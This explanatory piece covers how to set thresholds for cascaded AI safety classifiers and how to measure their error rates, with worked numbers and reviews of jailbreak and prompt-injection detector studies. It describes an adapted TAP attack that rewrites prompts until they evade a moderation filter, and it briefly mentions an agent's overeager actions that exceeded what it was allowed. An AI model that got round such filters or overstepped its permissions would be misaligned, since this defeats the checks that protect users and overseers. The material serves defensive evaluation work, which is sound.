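Companies can also find out more about the user. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals a more permissive filter, with three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations:

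| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 46 blocks under Defense Access may be correct, because that level covers work such as malware analysis, while simulated attacks belong to the Red Team level.

Verification changes the best decision because it changes the odds that a request is an attack. Suppose 1 in 100 requests of a certain kind comes from an attacker, a missed attack costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $1. Allowing such a request costs $10 on average and blocking it costs 99 cents, so the filter should block it. Now suppose defenders are 100 times as likely as attackers to pass verification. Among verified users, only about 1 such request in 10,000 is an attack. Allowing it costs about 10 cents on average and blocking it costs about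 $1, so the filter should allow it.

Verification is also imperfect. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants and says that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. Reviews for Red Team Access can take weeks, and independent researchers currently can't get that access.

### The expected loss

The average cost per request combines both kinds of mistake with the cost of running the models:

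loss = b(1 − R)M + (1 − b)F·W + c₁ + e·c₂

R and F describe the whole filter, M is the cost of a missed attack, and W is the cost of a false alarm. The last two terms in the formula are the running cost from the previous section.

The following example uses models A and B on the service with a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. All the numbers are invented. A missed attack costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $1, a call to B costs a tenth of a cent, and A costs almost nothing. The operator can choose among these thresholds:

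| Model and threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Daily loss if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 87% | 1% | $23,000 |
| A, medium | 98% | 8% | $82,000 |
| A, low | 99.5% | 20% | $200,500 |
| B, very high | 81% | 0.1% | $21,000 |
| B, high | 92% | 0.5% | $14,000 |
| B, medium | 97% | 2% | $24,000 |
| B, low | 99% | 5% | $52,000 |

An operator who tuned each model separately would choose the high threshold for both. The next table shows the daily loss for a cascade that blocks only what both models flag, assuming for now that their errors are independent.

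| | B very high | B high | B medium | B low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A high** | $29,600 | $20,000 | $15,800 | $14,400 |
| **A medium** | $20,800 | $10,300 | **$6,600** | $7,100 |
| **A low** | $19,800 | $9,700 | $7,700 | $11,700 |

The separately tuned pair loses $20,000 a day, which is worse than using B alone. It misses 20 attacks because each model was set to avoid false alarms that the other would have cleared. The best pair uses a lower threshold for both models, missing about five attacks and raising about 1,600 false alarms.

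The best threshold for one model also depends on the other's. When A's threshold is high, B's should be low, because A sends B few harmless requests that it could wrongly flag. When A's threshold is medium, a low threshold for B would cause 4,000 false alarms a day, so a medium threshold works better for B.

Changing the prices moves the best pair:

| Cost of a missed attack | Cost of a false alarm | Best thresholds | Attacks caught | False alarms a day |
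|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | A high, B high | 80 | 50 |
| $1,000 | $1 | A medium, B medium | 95 | 1,600 |
| $1,000 | $0.10 | A low, B low | 98.5 | 10,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1 | A low, B low | 98.5 | 10,000 |

The third row may help explain the complaints about Fable 5. When rerouting makes each false alarm less harmful, the best thresholds allow many more of them, so users can see more interventions than they would from a filter that refuses. In the last two rows, the best pair is at the corner of the grid, so the operator should also try thresholds lower than any listed.

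### A procedure for tuning the pair

Few operators know M and W well enough to rely on the formula alone. Limits on refusals and escalations are easier to agree on and lead to a workable procedure.

1. **Set the two limits.** Suppose the operator will refuse at most 0.2% of harmless traffic and can afford to run B on 8% of all traffic.
2. **Set A's threshold on known attacks.** Lower it until A flags nearly all of them, then run A on ordinary traffic to check that it escalates no more than 8%. If it escalates more, the operator needs a better first model or a larger budget. Raising the threshold to fit the budget loses attacks that B can never recover.
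3. **Set B's threshold on what A flags.** The limits allow B to flag 0.2 / 8 = 2.5% of the harmless requests it receives. In a sample of 400,000 ordinary requests, A would escalate about 32,000. The operator sorts these by B's score and puts the threshold just below the 800th highest.
4. **Try neighbouring pairs.** A slightly higher threshold for A leaves room for a lower one for B, and the other way round. If rough prices are available, the expected loss can decide between pairs that meet both limits.
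5. **Test the chosen pair on fresh data.** The best of a dozen pairs on one data set owes part of its lead to luck, so the test needs attacks and traffic that played no part in the choice.
6. **Repeat when something changes.** This includes changes in the traffic, in either model and in the chatbot itself.

The third step matters because the requests that A flags are harder to classify than ordinary ones. Suppose B flags harmless requests five times as often in this group as in ordinary traffic, roughly the overlap that a correlation of 0.1 produced earlier. If the operator set B to flag 2.5% of ordinary traffic, B would flag 12.5% of the harmless requests that A flags. The cascade would then refuse 1% of harmless traffic, five times the limit.

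The same overlap changes the best pair of thresholds in the grid. With both thresholds at medium, false alarms would rise from 1,600 to 8,000 a day and the loss from $6,600 to about $13,000. Moving B's threshold back to high would reduce the loss to about $11,900.

A sample of live traffic also contains some real attacks, and these tend to have the highest scores. At the base rate in the example, the 32,000 escalated requests would include about 39 attacks. These hardly affect the threshold when the operator sets it at the 800th-highest score. With a refusal limit of 0.02%, the operator would use the 80th-highest score instead, and attacks could make up almost half of the top 80. Someone would then have to read the top-scoring requests and remove the attacks, or the threshold would be too high.

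The sixth step is easy to forget when only one model has changed. A new version of A sends B a different mix of requests, so B's threshold needs checking even if B hasn't changed. Filters that read a chatbot's activations also need their thresholds checked when the chatbot is replaced. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A sudden change in the escalation rate is a useful early sign that the thresholds no longer fit, since the operator can measure it every day without labels.

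Retuning also leaves customers unsure what they will get next month. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that any benchmark score for Fable 5 with its classifiers on may go out of date, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

### Calibrating the second model as if it stood alone

In its cascade of two text classifiers, Anthropic set the larger one to flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone, rather than following the third step.

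A cascade that refuses only when both models flag can't refuse more than its second model would alone, so refusals on similar traffic stay at or below 0.1% wherever the first threshold is set. The team could therefore adjust the first stage without changing the second. The team also didn't need a large collection of escalated conversations, which a company doesn't have until the first stage is running.

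The drawback is that the filter may leave part of its refusal limit unused. With the 0.2% limit from the procedure, this method would set B to flag 0.2% of ordinary traffic. If B flags the harmless requests that A passes to it five times as often as it flags ordinary traffic, the cascade would refuse only 0.08% of ordinary traffic. On the bell-shaped score curves used earlier, B's recall would be about 86% at this method's threshold, compared with 92% at the threshold from step 3, so the cascade would miss about five more attacks a day.

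Anthropic's own results suggest that it lost much less than that. The single exchange classifier that came before the cascade was also set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and it refused 0.038% of live traffic. The cascade refused 0.036%. If the first stage had been clearing many of the second stage's false alarms, the cascade's rate should have been much lower. The two text classifiers probably flag mostly the same harmless conversations, in which case calibrating the second one alone gives nearly the same threshold as calibrating the pair. (The comparison is rough, because the cascade's second stage was a newer model and the two rates may come from different periods.)

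A probe and a text classifier probably overlap less, so the shortcut would waste more of the limit. In their probe experiments, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the combined systems instead.

### Which calls are worth paying for?

With more than two models, the operator also has to decide which ones to run on which requests. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who study how best to combine several monitors under a cost limit. Anthropic chose a simpler two-stage design.

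The grid shows how a cost limit affects the choice. Lowering A's threshold from high to medium while keeping B on medium sends B about 70,000 more requests a day, 11 of them attacks. B catches nearly all of those attacks, which saves about $10,700. The extra false alarms cost $1,400 and the extra calls cost $70, so the net gain is about $9,200, or 13 cents per extra call.

Lowering A's threshold again, from medium to low, sends B another 120,000 requests, only one or two of which are attacks. The extra calls to B save about $1,500 but lead to false alarms that cost $2,400. The operator should therefore stop at medium, even if the calls are free.

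If B could handle only 50,000 requests a day, the operator should send it the ones with the highest scores from A, because those calls save the most money. A call that saves one cent would no longer be worth making, because it would use capacity that could go to a call that saves 13 cents.

A human reviewer fits into the same calculation as a third, much more expensive monitor. With both models on medium, the cascade flags about 1,700 requests a day, of which about 1,600 are harmless. At $5 per review, checking them all would cost about $8,500. If each false alarm costs $1, even a perfect reviewer would save at most $1,600. But if a false alarm interrupted a long programming task and cost $50, the same reviews would save up to $80,000. An operator can therefore have good reason to have a person review an agent's flagged actions but rely on the filter alone for a chatbot.

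These calculations treat the error rates as known and fixed, but attackers respond to the thresholds. If they learn which requests A passes without a second check, the requests below its threshold will contain more than one or two attacks.

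## How can the error rates of such a filter be measured?

To set thresholds, an operator needs to know the filter's recall and false-positive rate, but can only estimate them from samples. Better filters are harder to measure because they must process a lot of traffic before they make any mistakes.

### How many items a test needs

If a filter checks n harmless requests and flags none, its false-positive rate F could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when F is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on F. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests with no false alarms.

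Liu's results show why the bound matters. The Horizon-Labs classifier flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless tool outputs, which is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.9%. It flagged 0.7% of 1,533 harmless outputs from a second benchmark, τ-bench.

Estimating a rate takes many more items than showing that it is low. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, study how social media companies could report their filters' errors under EU law. They aim for an estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% probability. For a rate p, that takes

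n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 96 / p

At a rate of 0.05%, n is about 190,000. The test has to produce about 96 errors, however rare they are.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes little human work, because the filter processes the 190,000 requests by itself and people only need to read the hundred or so that it flags. Measuring recall is harder because somebody has to find real attacks first.

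Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. If that means nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first check's miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. More runs would even out the classifier's inconsistent answers, but they would still cover only 52 actions.

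The interval also doesn't account for any bias in how Anthropic chose the actions. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also tuned the first check on the same set, which probably makes its recall look better than it is.

Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-positive rate on 10,000 tool calls, which gives a confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. However, it doesn't explain how it confirmed that all 10,000 were harmless. If some of the roughly 40 blocked calls were in fact harmful, the real false-positive rate is lower.

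All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but large attack sets often contain near copies. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found that one public set of jailbreaks used the same harmful request throughout and varied mainly the string of characters at the end. A tester may learn little more from 500 such prompts than from one. The team therefore built a new set with 850 different requests. In this case the results were nearly the same on both sets. When protecting Llama 2, a detector called MTK, which examines a model's activations, caught 11.4% of the original prompts and 11.2% of the new ones.

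### Attacks that nobody reviews

A cascade makes it easy to overestimate recall. Reviewers tend to read the requests that the first stage escalates, since most of the known attacks are there. But recall calculated from those requests alone leaves out the attacks that the first stage missed.

In the earlier example, model A escalates 98 of 100 attacks and model B confirms 90 of them. Reviewers who read everything A escalated would find 98 attacks and calculate a recall of 90 / 98, or about 92%. The true recall is 90%, so the error is small.

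Now suppose attackers use a new disguise, and A escalates only 60 of the 100 attacks, of which B confirms 55. The reviewers find 60 attacks and again calculate a recall of 92%, although the filter now stops only 55%. Their figure is B's recall on the requests it receives, which need not change when A gets worse. Raising A's threshold could even improve the figure, because the attacks that still reached B would be the most obvious ones.

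(Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs when only patients with a positive first test go on to have the examination that settles the diagnosis.)

Reviewers can estimate how many attacks a filter misses by reading a random sample of the traffic it let through. Suppose the filter blocks 90 real attacks and lets 1,000,000 requests through. Reviewers read 10,000 of those requests and find one attack. Each sampled request represents 100, so the filter missed about 100 attacks and its recall is about 90 / 190, or 47%.

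One attack is very little evidence, though. The 95% interval for the number of missed attacks runs from about 3 to 560, so recall could be between 14% and 97%. Even if the reviewers had found no attacks, the filter could have missed up to 300.

To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, the reviewers would have to read about 960,000 requests. At one minute each, that is eight years of full-time work.

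If human reviewers misjudge one harmless request in 1,000 as an attack, they will report about ten false attacks in a sample of 10,000. Scaling up from that sample would add about 1,000 misses that never happened, so every attack they find needs a second review. Automated graders can be much worse. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a grader from the HarmBench benchmark had marked as harmful, only three met their stricter standard of giving usable help.

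Liu avoids the labeling problem by using simulated tasks. Liu first runs the correct tool calls in a clean environment, where the outputs are certain to be harmless, then plants an attack, repeats the same calls, and labels every output that changed as an injection. This works well in a benchmark, but live traffic has no clean copy to compare with.

### Looking where misses are likely

Reviewers can find more missed attacks by concentrating on requests that scored just below the first model's threshold. They then have to weight each discovery by the number of requests it represents. In this invented example, they split their 10,000 readings equally between high-scoring and low-scoring requests:

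| Score of the unflagged requests | Requests | Missed attacks | Requests read | Attacks found, on average | Each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 9 | 10 |
| Far below it | 950,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 190 |

The estimate is correct on average and about as precise as one from a random sample of 36,000 requests. But if all 100 missed attacks had scored far below the threshold, the estimate would be less precise than one from a random sample of 10,000. This is a real risk because GuardChain's first model gave many unfamiliar attacks very low scores. Reviewers who read only the requests near the threshold would never find such attacks.

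Wei and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on a simple keyword filter for toxic comments on news sites. They used another classifier's scores to divide the comments into equal-sized groups. They labeled a few comments from each group, then drew most of the rest of their sample from the groups where the labels varied most. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. A poor classifier would make the method less efficient but could not bias the result, because people still decided which comments were toxic.

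The reduction in labeling can be larger when errors are rarer. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the items into groups and favor the items in each group that look most likely to be errors. On a classifier of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way measured the error rate about as accurately as 900 random ones. On a small breast cancer data set, favoring likely errors without using groups did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly.

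In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) use the labels collected so far to decide which items to label next. They designed their method for problems with as few as one positive in a million items. None of these three studies involved attackers trying to get low scores, so an operator of a security filter should expect smaller savings and keep part of the sample random.

### What live traffic can show

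The easiest rate to measure on live traffic is the refusal rate, but it mixes correct blocks with false alarms:

refusal rate = bR + (1 − b)F

The cascade of A and B has a refusal rate of 0.009% + 0.04%, or about 0.05%. If attacks became ten times as common, the refusal rate would rise to 0.13% even though the filter had not changed. A filter can also lower its refusal rate by missing more attacks.

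The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's filter is a refusal rate. Reviewers could easily estimate the false-positive rate from it by reading a random sample of refusals. If they judged 300 out of 400 harmless, the false-positive rate would be about three quarters of 0.05%, or 0.0375%.

That figure came from a shadow deployment, which measures how often a filter would escalate and refuse real requests without affecting any users. A shadow deployment also reduces the labeling needed to compare two filters, because the operator can run both on the same traffic and label only the requests on which they disagree. If the new filter flags 30 attacks that the old one missed, and misses 10 that the old one flagged, the operator knows that the new one has higher recall on that traffic, even without knowing either filter's recall.

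Shadow deployment can't show how people respond to being blocked. A harmless user who is blocked might rephrase the question, and an attacker would know to try something else. The problem is worse for agents. In shadow mode, an agent carries out the action that the filter would have stopped, so everything it does afterwards may differ from what it would have done with the filter on.

Developers have to set a filter's thresholds on other data before it sees any live traffic, and the resulting false-positive rate may not carry over. The first two versions of Anthropic's filter were both set to a 0.1% refusal rate on the WildChat dataset. Both refused a smaller share of live traffic than that, but one version's rate was nearly twice the other's, a difference the WildChat rates did not show.

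Data that is tidier than real chat can cause errors in the other direction. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of carefully written instructions, and then tested them on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. These are their results for a linear probe on Llama 2, with recall averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak:

| Data used to set the threshold | Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate on ToxicChat | Average recall |
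|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 5% | 19.8% | 95.4% |
| ToxicChat | 5% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| ToxicChat | 1% | 1.2% | 36.3% |

The probe performs worse with real users than the first row suggests. With only 200 prompts, some error in the threshold is inevitable, but the team calculated that chance would rarely push the actual rate above 9%. The results on WildChat were similar. Thresholds set on Dolly produced rates above the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chatbot.

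Thresholds set on one of the two real-user collections worked better on the other, though not perfectly. WildChat is therefore a better starting point than Dolly, but Tehabsim and colleagues warn that software, not people, decided which of its prompts were harmless, and that it does not represent every deployment. A company whose customers mostly run programming agents, for example, will have very different traffic. WildChat also contains only conversations that users agreed to share.

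### Six filters on matched prompts

Xin and colleagues tested six filters in a study published at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They merged several public benchmarks and removed near duplicates, which left 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

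The team first ran the filters on these prompts without any jailbreaks:

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI o3, prompted as a judge | 99% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that developers tend to tune filters for high recall and should now focus on reducing false positives. The description of high-recall tuning fits LlamaGuard, GradSafe and o3 fairly well, but not OpenAI's API or InjecGuard, which missed 23% and 53% of the harmful prompts, respectively. PromptGuard's perfect recall is uninformative because it also flagged every harmless prompt.

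The false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, since every harmless prompt was about a sensitive subject. Small differences between the filters don't mean much, because the gap between 5% and 6% is only about four prompts. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 100% of the harmless prompts here, but only 2.9% of the harmless inputs in Jacob and colleagues' benchmark. Different settings may explain part of that difference, but an operator who saw only one of the two results would have badly misjudged the filter.

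The study then applied ten jailbreak methods to seven chatbots and checked both prompts and answers, except with GradSafe, which can check only prompts. At least one filter could detect nearly all of the methods, but this is weak evidence on its own because one of the filters flags everything. The results for o3 are better evidence, because in most tests it let through less than 5% of the attacks while passing 86% of the matched harmless prompts.

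### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most of those jailbreaks came from methods that don't account for filters. Xin and colleagues also changed one of them, TAP, in which an LLM keeps rewriting a prompt until the chatbot gives a harmful answer. Their version kept rewriting until the answer also got past OpenAI's moderation API.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | Success rate | Average rounds of rewriting |
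|---|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% | – |
| Filter present, ordinary TAP | 28.4% | 2.0 |
| Filter present, TAP adapted to it | 88.3% | 3.4 |

The filter appears to stop about seven in ten otherwise successful jailbreaks from the ordinary attack, but only about one in ten from the adapted attack, which takes just one or two more rounds. This small test covered one attack and one filter, but it shows how much recall measured on fixed attacks can overstate protection.

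Fixed test sets are still useful because they take few resources to rerun, and a drop in recall is easy to notice when every version of a filter is tested on the same attacks. They become less informative as developers train and tune on them.

Human red-teamers look for whatever the current filter misses, so they can find weaknesses that no existing test set covers. But their results depend on their skill, pay and available time, and don't provide a false-negative rate.

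When a red-team exercise finds nothing, the 3/n rule can roughly estimate how high the discovery rate could still be. Anthropic's paid participants spent about 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at a steady rate, people with similar skills and tools could still find as many as one per 580 hours. A better-equipped team might need far less time to find one.

### Why high benchmark scores predict little

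Accuracy is the share of all items that a filter classifies correctly. When attacks are rare, a filter can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. The keyword filter that Wei and colleagues built had an accuracy of nearly 95%, but it found only 33% of the toxic comments. Since 5.9% of the comments were toxic, a filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of 94.1%.

F1 ignores correctly passed items, which avoids that problem, but it still depends on how many attacks the test contains. Here are two invented filters:

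| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 if half the items are attacks | F1 if 1 in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| D | 80% | 0.1% | 0.89 | 0.14 |

Filter C does best on the balanced test, but on the service with a million requests a day, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 for filter D. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how well detectors rank attacks above harmless prompts and also testing them at thresholds that keep false positives low.

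A filter can also score high because its test data resembles its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 public data sets to train and test linear probes that detect attacks. A probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same data sets. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one data set at a time for testing.

This is partly because many of the data sets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe could score well by recognizing where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. *PIDS-Bench* found a similar gap in three detectors that its developers had trained. All three had an F1 above 0.96 on familiar data but flagged many harmless prompts about security.

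An average can also hide a kind of attack that the filter almost always misses. In one test by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on jailbreaks that repeat a single request. It caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because the attacks had nearly identical scores and a slight change in the threshold affected most of them at once. Reporting recall separately for each kind of attack reveals such gaps.

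Liu found that even the ranking of detectors changes from one benchmark to another. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and programming advice, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught these no more often than instructions it wasn't trained on.

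False-positive rates carried over better when the text was of the same type. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo's tool outputs usually did so on τ-bench's as well. Rates on ordinary text predicted rates on these tool outputs poorly. One detector from ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. An operator can check for this problem by running a detector on a few thousand outputs from its own tools before relying on it.
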